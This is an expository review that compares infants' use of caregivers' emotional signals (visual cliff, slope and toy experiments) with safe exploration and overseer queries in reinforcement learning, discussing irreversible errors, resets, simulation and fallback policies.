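# Learning to defer to an overseer's signals before acting: infant social referencing and safe exploration in reinforcement learning

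## Why learning by trial and error needs a warning from someone else

In social referencing, a person uses someone else's emotional reaction to an unclear situation to decide how to respond to it. Infants begin to do this towards the end of their first year, usually with a parent or another caregiver. Reinforcement learning (RL) is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, tries actions and adjusts its behaviour to obtain more reward. Infants and RL agents can make some mistakes only once, so they cannot learn to avoid those mistakes by trial and error.

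An infant who has just begun to walk stands at the top of a staircase, next to a legged robot. *Decisions at the Brink* (Karasik, Tamis-LeMonda and Adolph, 2016) describes two sources of information, perceptual and social, for an infant in almost exactly this situation. The infant can peer over the edge or feel for it with a foot, and might also hear a mother screaming at the infant to stop. The robot has cameras, joint sensors and a control program shaped by its earlier training. If its designers gave it no way to take in a scream, the scream will not affect what it does.

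Trial and error serves infants well when they are learning to walk. Infants aged 12 to 19 months averaged 2,368 steps and 17 falls an hour in the free play recorded for *How Do You Learn to Walk?*, and the falls did them little harm. Ossmy, Han and colleagues (2024) note in *Walking and falling* that infants are light, slow and close to the floor, rarely cry after a fall, and go back to playing within about two seconds. To test whether such minor consequences help learning, they trained a simulated two-legged robot 12,500 times on walking paths taken from real infants, with penalties for falling that ranged from zero to 100 times the standard amount. The robot walked farthest and best with no penalty, on both new and familiar paths.

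According to Ossmy and colleagues, falls injure only about 3% of infants, mostly when the infant drops from a height such as a balcony or a flight of stairs. Still, Nationwide Children's Hospital's *Stair Safety* reports that more than 93,000 American children under five needed emergency treatment for stair injuries each year from 1999 to 2008. An infant who has fallen hundreds of times without pain has excellent evidence that falling is harmless, but that evidence is misleading on a staircase.

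### What social referencing involves

Aktar, Mandell and colleagues (2015), in *Infants' Temperament and Mothers', and Fathers' Depression Predict Infants' Attention to Objects*, divide social referencing into three components, following earlier work by Feinman and colleagues. The infant must attend to the adult's emotional signal, link it to its referent (the thing it is about), and regulate their own behaviour in response. On the staircase, the infant must notice the mother's alarm, work out that it concerns the stairs and not the cat on the landing, and then stay put or back away. The direction of the adult's head and gaze helps the infant link the signal to its referent. An infant could succeed at one step and fail at the next, for instance by becoming upset at the scream but stepping forward anyway.

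Ehli, Wolf and colleagues (2020), in *Determining the Function of Social Referencing*, say social referencing appears at 7 to 10 months, while Aktar and colleagues say 10 to 14. The estimates probably differ in part because the researchers count different behaviors, since looking at an adult is easier than acting on the adult's expression. The ability is useful at either age because infants are starting to move around on their own, but know almost nothing about what can hurt them and cannot yet follow an explanation. *Hold on Tight! Linking Emotions and Actions in the Infant Brain* describes social referencing as a way for infants to draw on their caregivers' expertise and explore safely. The best-known demonstration is the visual cliff, a glass-covered drop that infants cross or refuse to cross depending on their mother's expression.

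### How reinforcement learning works

An RL agent acts in a series of steps. At each one it is in some state, which for the robot might be its joint angles and camera image. Its policy, the rule by which it chooses an action in each state, produces an action, such as a set of torques for the legs. The environment then returns a new state and a reward, which is just a number: positive for progress, say, and negative for a fall. As Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, sets it out, the aim is to find the policy $\pi$ with the highest expected total reward from the starting state $s_0$,

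$$V_\pi(s_0)=\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T}R(s_t,a_t)\right],$$

where $R(s_t,a_t)$ is the reward for taking action $a_t$ in state $s_t$. Nobody tells the agent which actions are good. It builds up that information gradually, as *Learning to Play* (2026) puts it, by interacting with the environment.

To learn by trial and error, an agent has to explore, which means taking actions that look worse on present knowledge but could teach it something. A common method is to take the best-known action most of the time and occasionally pick one at random. In a video game the worst outcome is a lost life, but a random leg movement at the top of a staircase could cause a dangerous fall. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), an influential list of research problems, points out that standard exploration methods do nothing to avoid such dangers. It also warns that more sophisticated exploration could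 do more harm than random actions, because an agent that pursues a bad plan consistently gets further with it. In the paper's example, a person who wants to learn about tigers needs very little prior knowledge to see that buying a book about them is safer than buying a tiger, but a newly initialised agent lacks even that knowledge.

Safe exploration is learning about an unknown environment without taking unacceptable actions in the process. The difficulty is avoiding these actions while still learning. In *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, Wendl, As and colleagues (2026) tolerate poor performance during learning but require the safety constraint to hold in every training episode, including the first.

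"Catastrophe" here covers actions that meet either of two slightly different definitions. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) defines a catastrophe as an error that nobody can repair; a self-driving car cannot make up for a crash, however well it drives later. *Trial without Error* (Saunders, Sastry and colleagues, 2017) calls an action catastrophic if the human overseer deems it unacceptable under any circumstances, even at the start of training. Hitting a pedestrian is catastrophic under both definitions, while driving slowly is merely poor. The definitions differ when an overseer forbids a reversible action or fails to forbid an irreversible one.

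### Heaven or Hell

A "model-free" agent learns directly from rewards without building a model of how the world works. Saunders and colleagues point out that, without prior knowledge, such an agent learns to avoid a catastrophic action only after it has tried that action or a similar one. A heavier penalty doesn't prevent the first catastrophe, because the penalty comes after the act.

Plaut and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with a simple problem they call "Heaven or Hell". An agent must choose between two actions it has never tried. One leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever, and the agent can't observe anything that tells it which is which.

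A short calculation shows why no algorithm can avoid this problem. Suppose Heaven gives a reward of 1 at every step and Hell gives 0, and the agent goes left with probability $p$. Compared with an agent that knows where Heaven is, its expected shortfall over $T$ steps is $(1-p)T$ if Heaven is on the left and $pT$ if Heaven is on the right. The two worlds look identical before the first step, so $p$ must be the same in both, and one of the two shortfalls must be at least $T/2$. Learning theorists call this shortfall regret, and they usually want an algorithm's regret per step to shrink towards zero over time. Here, in the worse of the two worlds, it is always at least a half. The agent learns which world it is in immediately after its first step, but by then it is too late to use that information.

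Caution alone does not solve the problem either. If the agent has a third option of standing still for no reward, always choosing it keeps the agent out of Hell but also means it never reaches Heaven.

Learning safely is easier in real environments than in the two-action example, because dangerous things often resemble each other and a learner can generalise from a near miss. But the problem remains with more than two actions. Ebtekar and Cohen (2026), in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, cite a result that in fully general environments, to end up with an optimal policy, an agent must eventually try every finite sequence of actions, including those that lead to states it cannot leave. They conclude that in such environments an agent cannot guarantee safety on its own and needs some outside guidance.

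### The ways out, and what each assumes

Much of learning theory avoids the problem by assuming that every error is recoverable. Sometimes the assumption is explicit, as when the agent is assumed to be able to get from any state to any other. It can also be implicit in how success is defined. Plaut and colleagues observe that some definitions compare the agent only with what was still possible after its earlier mistakes. By that standard, an agent that has trapped itself in a state where all actions are equally bad is performing perfectly.

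Another solution is to reset the agent so that each attempt starts afresh. In *REVERSAL-BENCH*, Shaik and Venkataraman (2026) measured how much agents depend on resets. If every step carries a chance of at least $\varepsilon$ of entering a state with no exit, the chance of having avoided such a state after $t$ steps is at most $(1-\varepsilon)^t$. When $\varepsilon$ is one in a thousand, this limit is 37% after 1,000 steps and under 1% after 5,000. In one of their experiments, a simulated robot arm learned to move objects around a table. As they moved the goals closer to the table's edge, the share of test runs that ended with the object permanently out of reach rose from 10% to 95% for agents without resets and stayed at zero for agents with them. They then added a shelf just below the edge, within the arm's reach. Objects left the table as often as before, but no run ended in a trap, which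 is good evidence that the failures were caused by irreversibility rather than the difficulty of the task. Resets therefore work only if someone can restore the starting conditions, and a parent who carries a fallen infant back to the top of the stairs cannot undo an injury such as a broken arm.

Robots can make their errors in simulation, where they do no damage, and this works rather well for learning to climb stairs. In *Explicit Stair Geometry Conditioning for Robust Humanoid Locomotion* (2026), a humanoid trained in simulation climbed real staircases of 5 and 33 steps without further tuning. A four-legged robot in *StairMaster* (2026) climbed open-backed stairs at 37 degrees in 28 of 30 attempts, and at 55 degrees in 19 of 30. The second result is impressive for such a steep stair, but 11 failures in 30 is alarming when the robot is expensive. *SafeFall* (2025), which trains humanoids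 to fall with less damage, reports that its policy cannot handle some terrain, including stairs and ledges, and that these often cause the worst damage in practice.

Training in simulation relies on the simulator containing the dangers that matter. Every simulator simplifies, and *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (2025) calls closing the gap between simulation and reality one of the field's most pressing challenges. Saunders and colleagues add that people are especially hard to simulate, and that safety matters most in tasks involving people.

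Designers can also supply prior knowledge by hard-coding a rule, such as one that makes a robot helicopter climb whenever it gets too near the ground. This works when the dangers are few and the designers know them all. Alternatively, they can train the agent to imitate human demonstrations before RL, but small departures from the human's behaviour may be unsafe, and the later RL may bring the dangerous behaviour back.

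Wendl and colleagues supply a conservative fallback policy instead. Before each action, their algorithm adds the safety cost incurred so far to a pessimistic estimate of the cost of taking the action and then reverting to the fallback. If the total is under a fixed safety budget, the agent may follow its new policy; otherwise it follows the fallback. They prove that this keeps the agent within its budget with high probability throughout learning. The proof assumes that the fallback is safe in every version of the environment the agent initially considers possible, and that the real environment is one of those versions. Someone who already knows enough about the environment must provide both the fallback and the set of possible versions, and this knowledge serves as a warning given before training starts.

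The remaining option is to consult an overseer, a person or system that sends the agent signals while it learns. The overseer may stop dangerous actions, as in the human intervention that Saunders and colleagues tested, or may answer when the agent asks. An overseer who stops actions must recognise every catastrophic one, whereas the mentors in Ebtekar and Cohen's scheme need to know only one safe thing to do.

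Relying on an overseer's warning assumes that a competent overseer is available in time. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* points out that an agent may take too many exploratory actions for a person to check, or take them too fast, and that it needs something safe to do while it waits. An agent that asks for help must also tell risky actions from harmless ones before trying them, which is much of what it was supposed to learn. Plaut and colleagues handle this by assuming that knowledge carries over between similar states, less reliably as the similarity declines, so the agent can ask when a state is unfamiliar.

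Given those drawbacks, it makes sense to use resets, simulators and built-in rules wherever they work. An overseer is worth having for dangers that cause harm no reset can undo, that the simulator leaves out and that the designers did not foresee.

### From signal to action

Deferring to an overseer takes several steps, and a learner can fail at any of them while managing the rest. The signal has to reach the learner and affect what it does. The learner then has to weigh the signal against its own evidence, since an infant who froze at every gasp would never go down a safe step. It also has to interpret the signal, but an infant can't tell from a frightened face alone why the person is afraid, and an agent can tell even less from a rating of 2 out of 10.

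Some overseers stop the learner from acting, while others only give advice. When no one offers guidance, the learner must know when to ask for it, which requires its confidence to be related to how often it is right. It must also judge how reliable the source is, because caregivers can be anxious about harmless things and human supervisors get tired.

Psychologists have studied these steps in infants, and computer scientists have built versions of them into agents, mostly separately. Ossmy and colleagues write that infancy and AI researchers "rarely capitalize on their complementary expertise". Their own robot is one exception, and it follows *Variety Wins*, which used soccer-playing robots to study how varied practice helps infants learn to walk. *The SocialAI School* (2023) instead tested RL agents on social cues drawn from developmental psychology. In one of its tasks, another character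 says "cold", "warm" or "hot" as the agent gets closer to the right object, and the agent has to work out what the words mean. Those hints lead towards a reward, whereas a warning on a staircase has to turn the learner away from something it has never experienced.

The likeness between an infant who looks up at a parent and an agent that queries its overseer is a hypothesis, and there is reason to doubt part of it. Ehli and colleagues review a long dispute over whether infants look up to get information about something unclear or to seek comfort, as they would whenever they were upset. Most studies find that infants look more at an unfamiliar experimenter than at their own mother, which fits the search for information. But the few studies that varied the threat found more looking when the threat was greater, which fits comfort better. For example, infants looked up more after a toy dog had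 barked than before. An infant who wants comfort can still learn from the adult's face, so the warning may work on either account.

Ehli and colleagues suggest that both accounts hold, but under different conditions, with infants looking to adults for information when a situation is ambiguous but mild and for comfort when it is more clearly threatening. No study had tested this combined account when they wrote. If they are right, an infant who glances at an adult from the top of a steep staircase would probably be seeking comfort more than advice.

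## How a caregiver's expression changes what an infant does

The visual cliff is a table with a strong glass top. A patterned surface lies directly beneath the glass on one half of the table and lower down on the other, so an infant who crawls across sees a drop but feels a solid surface. Psychologists first used the table to study how infants perceive depth. In 1985, Sorce, Emde, Campos and Klinnert used it to test whether a mother's facial expression could change what an infant does at the edge.

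### The 1985 experiment

Sorce and colleagues wanted a drop that an infant could not easily judge, and chose 30 cm because infants in pilot tests paused at the edge of a drop that deep and looked at their mothers. The infants in the main test were 12 months old and got around by crawling. Each mother stood at the far side of the table. As her infant approached the edge, she held a fixed expression, such as joy or fear, without speaking or gesturing. Each infant had one trial of up to 120 seconds.

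*When Infants Take Mothers' Advice* (Tamis-LeMonda, Adolph and colleagues, 2008) reports that 74% of infants crossed the drop when the mother showed joy and 73% when she showed interest, but only 11% crossed when she showed anger and none when she showed fear. The result for sadness was in between, which makes sense if infants treat the expression as information about the drop, since a sad parent is not usually warning of danger.

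The fear group contained only 17 infants, so the true crossing rate could be above zero. If 16% of all infants would cross towards a frightened mother, about one in twenty groups of 17 would contain no crossers. However, a rate of 16% would still be far below 74%.

The researchers repeated the test with little or no drop, because infants might have stopped simply because a silent, frightened face was strange and upset them. According to *Visual Cliff Experiment*, a teaching module from I-LABS, an infant research institute at the University of Washington, nearly 75% of the infants never looked at their caregiver. Those who did look, and saw fear, crossed anyway. A frightened face therefore does not stop infants in every setting, though the evidence for this comes only from the few who looked. The other infants' behavior shows only that infants seldom look up when the way ahead seems safe.

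### Doubts about the cliff

Karasik and colleagues doubt that the 30 cm drop was ambiguous. In tests, the highest real drop that individual 12-month-old crawlers could manage ranged from 6 to 23 cm, and infants of that age avoid crawling over a real drop of 30 cm. Walk's older study on the glass table, *Two types of depth discrimination by the human infant*, found a similar limit. Mothers could coax most infants across when the surface lay 5 inches (13 cm) below the glass, but few infants over 10 months crossed when it lay 10 inches (25 cm) below.

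If the 30 cm drop looked dangerous to most of the infants, the mother's fear only confirmed what they could already see, and the more surprising result is that 74% crossed when she smiled. Perhaps the smile overrode their own judgement, but the feel of the solid glass may also have encouraged them, since infants quickly discover that it will hold them.

The glass also let infants go past the edge and still be counted as avoiding the drop. In the fear condition, 11 of the 17 infants went over the brink and then came back. The researchers counted them all as avoiders because none reached their mother. Karasik and colleagues point out that over a real drop, these infants would have fallen as soon as they put their hands past the edge. By that standard, 65% of the fear group went over, not far below the 74% who crossed in the joy condition.

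That comparison is a little unfair to the original experiment, because some of the infants who failed to cross when the mother showed joy may also have gone over the brink and come back. The mother's face probably did influence the 11 infants who turned round on the solid glass, since most infants with a smiling mother kept going. But it influenced them too late to have prevented a fall without the glass.

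About 40% of the infants in each condition dropped out before giving usable data. Karasik and colleagues suspect that the frozen, silent faces distressed them. In the worst case for the original conclusion, every lost infant would have stayed put in the joy condition and crossed in the fear condition, making the crossing rates 44% for joy and 40% for fear. That pattern is implausible, and any likelier one would leave a large gap between the two expressions. Still, the exact percentages are unreliable because so many infants dropped out.

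Later experiments had trouble getting infants to cross. Bradshaw, Goldsmith and Campos (1987) used a slightly smaller drop of 25.7 cm and had mothers pose positive expressions, yet 63% of the infants avoided it. *Is visual reference necessary?* (Vaish and Striano, 2004) also tested 12-month-olds with positive signals, and Tamis-LeMonda and colleagues note that those who saw only a positive face took 215 seconds on average to cross. Sorce and colleagues ended their trials at 120 seconds, so they would have recorded a crossing that slow as a refusal.

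Vaish and Striano also compared infants who saw their mother's encouraging face, heard her encouraging voice, or had both. Those who heard the voice, with or without the face, crossed faster than those who only saw the face. This matters for warnings because an infant can hear a voice without looking up, and according to Karasik and colleagues, most infants in the original experiment did not look at their mothers before crossing. Sorce and colleagues had forbidden mothers to speak, which removed what may be a parent's most effective signal.

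Which parent gives the signal seems to matter less. *Fathers' versus mothers' social referencing signals in relation to infant anxiety* (2014) describes an experiment that randomly assigned 81 infants aged 10 to 15 months to do the cliff task with their father or their mother. It found no difference between the two groups in how fast or how anxiously the infants crossed.

The two disappointing results with positive faces cast doubt on how far a smile can draw an infant over a drop, but they do not test whether a fearful face holds an infant back. The cliff is a poor place to measure that, because a drop of 25 or 30 cm keeps many infants back whatever expression their mother shows. Later researchers replaced the glass with real slopes and drop-offs that they could adjust to each infant's ability. Others stopped using heights and used things that infants would normally approach.

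### Toys and strangers

In a typical toy experiment, an infant meets an unfamiliar object, such as a mechanical toy, while the mother acts fearful or joyful towards it, sometimes using words as well. Tamis-LeMonda and colleagues, summarising this research, write that infants approach the toy more often when the mother shows joy and avoid it more often when she shows fear or anger.

The same holds for unfamiliar people. Walle, Reschke and Knothe, in *Social Referencing*, describe a 1989 experiment by Boccia and Campos in which a stranger entered the room and the caregiver greeted them in a stern or cheery voice. The tone affected how infants behaved with the stranger and how close they tried to stay to their parent. The caregiver was speaking to the stranger and gave the infant no instruction, so the infant could learn from a reaction that was not directed at them.

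In *The Infant as Onlooker*, Mumme and Fernald tested infants' responses to an adult who appeared only on video. The infants watched an actress react to an object with a positive, negative or neutral face and voice, and then had about 30 seconds to play with the objects from the video. HealthDay's *Tots Tune Into TV* gives the sample as 32 infants aged 10 months and 32 aged 12 months. After the actress reacted negatively to an object, the 12-month-olds avoided it and more often played with something else, but the 10-month-olds did not.

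A warning can also apply to an action. Repacholi and colleagues let 15-month-olds watch one adult do something while another adult reacted angrily. The infants then hesitated to do the same thing, though they had neither made the mistake nor been scolded, whereas learning by trial and error would have required them to make the mistake first.

Brain recordings suggest that 10-month-olds can interpret other people's emotions, although the television experiment did not show this. In *Hold on Tight! Linking Emotions and Actions in the Infant Brain*, 10-month-olds watched an actor touch an unfamiliar object with a happy or disgusted expression. They then saw the actor, now with a neutral face, either holding the object close or pushing it away. The infants' brain activity showed a larger slow wave when the actor pushed the object away after looking happy. Researchers associate this response with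 surprise or with updating an expectation, so the infants apparently expected a person who liked an object to keep it. Infants may begin using another person's emotions to predict what that person will do with an object before they use them to decide what to do with it themselves.

The television may also have made the task harder. In an earlier experiment by Walden and Ogan, infants aged 10 to 13 months held back from a toy when their own parent looked frightened of it.

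### Whether infants know what the emotion is about

An infant could avoid a toy after seeing a frightened adult without understanding that the adult was frightened of the toy. The infant might just catch the adult's fear, which psychologists call emotional contagion, and explore less as a result. Newborns in a nursery catch distress in the same way when one cries and the others start crying too. If an infant learned only by contagion, a scream on the staircase would make the infant wary of everything nearby, including the parent's outstretched hand.

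Repacholi and Meltzoff (2018) argue that contagion cannot be the whole explanation. If infants only caught the adult's emotion, they would hold back even when the object was unambiguous, and they do not. For example, some infants crossed the shallow cliff towards a frightened mother. Walle and colleagues add that infants on the cliff may smile at their mother's frightened face while still refusing to cross. Infants show somewhat more distress after negative expressions, but Repacholi and Meltzoff reply that an infant who understood the warning would be upset too.

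A better test shows the infant two objects and has the adult react emotionally to only one of them. If the infant has merely caught the adult's bad mood, it should be less willing to approach either object. In Mumme and Fernald's experiment, 12-month-olds avoided the object that the actress disliked and turned to other objects, which emotional contagion does not explain.

Moses, Baldwin and colleagues (2001), in *Evidence for referential understanding in the emotions domain*, examined how infants work out which object an adult means, at 12 and at 18 months. Infants at both ages used cues such as where the adult was looking and which way the adult's body was turned to decide whether an emotional outburst concerned the new object in front of them. They also checked the adult for these cues when it was unclear what the outburst was about. Infants do this kind of checking after they hear the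 alarm, to find out what caused it.

Other evidence suggests that the skill is still fragile at 12 months. In *An Examination of Referential and Affect Specificity with Five Emotions in Infancy* (2013), an actress on a screen reacted to one of two toys, first neutrally and then with anger, fear, sadness, happiness and surprise in turn. Infants aged 16 to 18 months treated the two toys differently after every emotion except sadness. Infants aged 12 to 14 months showed no sign of linking the emotion to the right toy. Each age group had only 20 infants, and following five emotions from the same actress is hard for a one-year-old, so this result doesn't refute the positive findings at 12 months, but it does suggest that younger infants need clear cues and a simple scene.

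A cliff gives a parent only one obvious thing to react to. Striano, Vaish and Benigno (2006), in *The meaning of infants' looks*, had some mothers look at the cliff while encouraging their infants, and had others look away and use only their voice. The infants crossed equally fast in both cases. They may not have needed the mother's gaze to guess what she was talking about, or they may have ignored what she was talking about and responded to her cheerful tone. The result is consistent with both explanations.

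### Warnings, encouragement and how long they last

Negative reactions generally affect infants more than positive ones, according to Ehli and colleagues. In Mumme and Fernald's experiment, infants avoided the disliked object but showed little sign of growing keener on the liked one. Later researchers had trouble coaxing infants across the cliff with smiles, which fits this pattern.

Such an imbalance makes sense because an infant may get hurt by wrongly ignoring a warning but only misses a toy by wrongly heeding one. But part of the difference could come from the experiments themselves. Most infants already like new toys, so a frown can reduce their interest more than a smile can increase it.

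A warning is also less useful if the infant forgets it as soon as the adult's face relaxes. Carver and Vaccaro showed 12-month-olds an adult's emotional reactions to new toys and recorded the infants' brain activity about 20 minutes later, while they looked at pictures of the toys. The infants paid more attention to toys that had drawn disgust than to those that had drawn a positive or neutral reaction, so they had retained something of the adult's reactions. However, the recordings measured attention and did not test whether the infants would avoid the toys.

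Rutkowska, Mermier and colleagues (2025), in *Emotional Movement Kinematics Guide Twelve‐Month‐Olds’ Visual, but Not Manual, Exploration*, found such a gap between noticing a signal and acting on it. They tested whether the way an adult moves an object is enough to influence an infant. Their videos showed an actor from the waist up, with the face hidden, picking up a toy and putting it in a box. The movement looked happy in some videos and fearful or disgusted in others. Adults who judged the videos told positive from negative 95% of the time. Fifty-four 12-month-olds watched one toy being moved in a positive way and another in a negative way, five times each, and then had up to 35 seconds with the real toys.

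The infants spent more of their looking time on the toy that the actor had moved happily, with an estimated 99.8% probability that the difference was real. The video had ended and the toys were motionless, so the infants must have connected the emotion with the object. Yet they touched both toys for about the same time. They reached first for the happily moved toy 55% of the time in the first trial and 45% in the second, which is no better than chance.

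These infants showed two of the three components of social referencing. They attended to the signal and linked it to its referent, but they did not regulate their behaviour in response. Rutkowska and colleagues suggest that movement without a face or voice may be too weak a signal to change what infants do with their hands, since reaching takes more effort than looking. They doubt that the infants were too young to hold back from a toy they wanted, because Mumme and Fernald's infants were the same age and managed it. A researcher who had measured only looking would have concluded that the signal worked, even though it might not have stopped an infant from touching a dangerous object.

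### Whether infants look for information or for comfort

These findings concern what infants do once they receive a signal, and don't explain why they look up in the first place. In 1996 Baldwin and Moses reviewed the evidence that infants look at adults for information, and argued that a simpler explanation fitted it equally well: a strange situation makes infants uneasy, they cannot calm themselves very well, and a parent's face helps.

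The two accounts assume quite different abilities in infants. To seek comfort, an infant only has to have learned that certain people make distress go away, but to seek information, an infant must treat the adult as someone who may know something the infant doesn't. Baldwin and Moses doubted that infants could do this, because even much older children fail explicit tests of what other people know or believe. Ehli and colleagues consider that objection weaker now, because infants have since passed tests that don't require them to answer questions, and very young children point to get information from knowledgeable partners but not from ignorant ones.

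Baldwin and Moses proposed distinguishing between the accounts by varying how familiar the adult is and how threatening the situation is. The predictions and findings below come from Ehli and colleagues, who reviewed the research on infants under two.

| What researchers measure | If infants seek information | If infants seek comfort | What studies found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looking at familiar and unfamiliar adults | More at the unfamiliar adult | More at the familiar adult | Mostly more at the unfamiliar adult |
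| Exploring after an adult's reaction | Follows the unfamiliar adult | Follows the familiar adult | Mixed |
| Distress | No clear prediction | Less with a familiar adult | Mostly no difference |
| Looking as threat rises | Less | More | More, in a few studies |
| Exploring as threat rises | Less | Less | Less, in a few studies |
| Distress as threat rises | No change | More | More, in a few studies |

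The familiarity result fits the information account's prediction that infants should look more at an unfamiliar adult, and it continues past infancy. In *Infants' social looking toward mothers and strangers*, Walden and Kim (2005) followed 61 children and found that they looked at adults, especially strangers, more often and faster at 24 months than at 18. But this is weaker support for the account than it seems, because only one of the three reasons its supporters give for the prediction involves looking for someone who knows the answer. That reason is that the experimenter knows more about the laboratory. The other two are that infants prefer new things in general and that they need longer to read an unfamiliar face.

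Researchers have tried to isolate the third reason, expertise, by testing infants at home, where the parent should be the expert. The infants still looked more at the experimenter. This counts against expertise, although the infants might have noticed that the experimenter was telling their parent what to do.

Infants look at their mothers less when they are closer to them. In many experiments the mother is right beside the infant, who can lean on her or touch her for comfort and so has no need to look. A low count of looks towards the mother could therefore mean that the infant had already got what it wanted from her. In one experiment, infants looked more at both adults when the experimenter was the one presenting a new toy. Ehli and colleagues suggest that the infants were getting information from the experimenter and reassurance from their mother that the experimenter could be trusted.

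Findings are mixed on whether infants' behavior after looking to an adult is influenced more by a parent or by an unfamiliar adult. In some experiments, infants explored more after the unfamiliar adult had reacted to a toy. In others, they approached only after hearing from their parent. In one experiment, they looked more at the toy when the information came from their mother but played with it more when it came from the experimenter.

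Threat should be the better test, because the two accounts predict opposite effects on how much infants look at the caregiver. When a situation is plainly dangerous, there is less to find out, so an infant who wants information should look less, while one who wants comfort should look more. The original cliff experiment cannot distinguish the accounts, even though it included a shallow condition. A 30 cm drop is both more frightening and more uncertain than no drop, so both accounts predict that infants will look at the caregiver more when they face the deeper drop.

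Striano and colleagues made a more useful comparison, between a 20 cm drop and a 56 cm drop. Judging by measurements on real drops, 20 cm is near the limit of what many crawlers can manage and 56 cm is far beyond it, so the deeper drop is more frightening but less uncertain. Infants aged 10 and 13 months took longer to cross the deep cliff, and their first looks at their mothers were also longer there. This favours the view that infants look to their mothers for comfort rather than information. The result is not conclusive, because an infant seeking information might also look longer at a mother's face when her expression contradicts how the drop looks.

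In a second experiment, Striano and colleagues used only the shallower drop and varied whether the mother addressed her infant. More infants became fussy when she gave no signal or talked to another adult than when she encouraged them. Infants who crossed without encouragement crossed just as fast as the others. Her encouragement seems to have kept infants calm enough to continue without making them any quicker to decide that the glass was safe, which again suggests that it gave them comfort more than information. The speed comparison may be misleading, however, because it includes only infants who crossed and so probably leaves out the most doubtful ones.

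Infants whose mothers fail to respond sometimes look to someone else. The dissertation *Social referencing in infancy* describes infants who faced an unsettling toy while their mother gave no guidance. They looked to another adult if one was present. Those who were alone with their mother looked at her more than infants who had received information did, and tried other ways of getting a response. They also avoided the toy and became less active. Infants seeking information would be expected to look to another adult, but infants seeking comfort would have a reason to do so too.

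A third possibility, and the closest to reinforcement learning, is that infants look at faces before acting because doing so has been rewarded. They looked, the parent smiled, they reached, and something nice happened. Pelaez, Virues-Ortega and Gewirtz (2012) used rewards to train a small group of 5-month-olds to behave in ways that resemble social referencing. Walle and colleagues accept that the training worked but deny that it explains what older infants do, because infants understand other people's intentions and recognise what an emotion is about. The experiment does show that a learner can acquire the outward behaviour from rewards alone, months before infants normally show it. It doesn't show whether ordinary family life provides the same training.

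### When a look resembles a query

A query is a request for the overseer's advice before the agent acts. An infant's look at an adult is comparable only if the infant looks because it is unsure what to do and the adult's response affects its choice. The experiments with toys show that the response affects the choice fairly often by 12 months, but whether uncertainty prompted the look is a separate question.

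On the information account, an infant at a drop behaves much like an agent that asks for help when it finds itself in an unfamiliar state. The infant can't tell whether the drop is safe, so it looks at someone who may know, and goes ahead or stays put depending on that person's expression.

On the comfort account, distress prompts the infant to look at the caregiver. The nearest equivalent would be an agent that called its overseer whenever its own estimate of danger was high. Such an agent would call at the top of a cliff, where it already had good reason to stop, but not before doing something dangerous that it had no reason to fear. Infants face many such dangers. A bottle of bleach or a brightly coloured pill does not look frightening, so an infant who looked up only when frightened would reach for either without looking up first. Asking would be most valuable in these cases, because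 the learner's own evidence gives no warning.

Ehli and colleagues propose that infants' reason for looking at adults shifts from information to comfort as a threat becomes clearer. If so, only some looks are queries. To test this, they recommend varying the adult's familiarity and the level of threat in the same experiment. The result could be hard to interpret because both accounts predict a shift in the same direction. As threat rises, the preference for unfamiliar adults should fade if infants are looking for information, and a preference for familiar adults should grow if they are looking for comfort. A weaker preference for unfamiliar adults would therefore fit both accounts. Only a reversal, with infants turning to their mother rather than the stranger once the situation became frightening, would clearly support the comfort account.

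Infants seldom ask caregivers for information, even if every look is counted as a request. Tamis-LeMonda and colleagues had mothers give advice whether or not their infants looked for it, because infants seek advice so rarely that an experiment on requested advice would have lost too many of them. Parents outside the laboratory also give advice without waiting for a look, and an infant facing the other way can still hear a shout. The evidence that infants respond to a caregiver's signals is thus considerably stronger than the evidence that they ask for them, and much of their protection depends on adults speaking first.

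## How infants weigh advice against their own judgement

The glass cliff made it hard to tell how much a warning added to what infants could already see. To measure this, researchers need to know what each infant can do, then vary the danger and the advice separately. A group at New York University did this with a walkway that tilted and, later, a platform that dropped.

### Finding each infant's limit

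Tamis-LeMonda and colleagues tested 24 infants aged 18 months on a carpeted walkway whose middle section could be tilted in steps of 2°. An experimenter walked beside each infant and caught any who fell, replacing the sheet of glass used in visual cliff experiments.

Each infant began with an easy slope of 4°, while the adults cheered and held out toys and dry cereal. After a success the experimenters made the slope 6° steeper, and after two failures in a row they made it 4° shallower. A refusal to walk counted as a failure. They continued until they found the steepest slope that the infant walked down at least two times in three, while failing at least two times in three on the next few steeper settings. That slope is the infant's borderline risk. Finding it took 31 trials on average. Borderline slopes ranged from 12° to 40°, so some infants could safely walk down slopes that were impossible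 for others of the same age.

In the second phase, the mother sat beyond the bottom of the slope, out of reach, and either encouraged or discouraged her infant in whatever way came naturally. The researchers told her to discourage the infant as if the slope were a sheet of ice. The infant faced five slopes under each kind of advice: 4°, 10° below the borderline, the borderline itself, 10° above it, and 50°. The researchers no longer offered toys or cereal. The experimenter held the infant still for the first two seconds of each trial so that the mother could give her advice before the infant set off.

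The experimenters told the mothers to ignore how steep the slope was. As a check, 18 members of the laboratory watched five-second clips of the mothers without seeing the slope. They distinguished encouragement from discouragement 89% of the time but identified the level of risk only 35% of the time, close to the 33% expected from guessing. The advice therefore contained no information about the slope, so following it could not help an infant choose better. Infants who followed it were presumably relying on their experience at home, where a mother's alarm usually signals danger.

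### Deference at the borderline

On borderline slopes, infants tried to walk on 74% of trials when their mothers encouraged them and 27% when their mothers discouraged them. The advice made no detectable difference on safe or risky slopes, where infants tried to walk on about 91% and 12% of trials. Nineteen of the 24 infants followed the group pattern on borderline slopes, four ignored their mothers on every slope, and one was inconsistent. None followed their mothers' advice on every slope. With only 24 infants, the study could have missed a small effect of advice on safe and risky slopes, but it would have to be far smaller than the effect on borderline ones.

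Experiments on the standard visual cliff use one shallow and one deep side. If the researchers had likewise used only the 4° and 50° slopes, they would have concluded that 18-month-olds do not take advice.

The infants' faces were positive or neutral on nearly every trial, and they frowned or whined no more when their mothers discouraged them than when their mothers encouraged them. The mothers' warnings evidently did not work by upsetting the infants, which is further evidence against the idea that infants merely catch an adult's fear.

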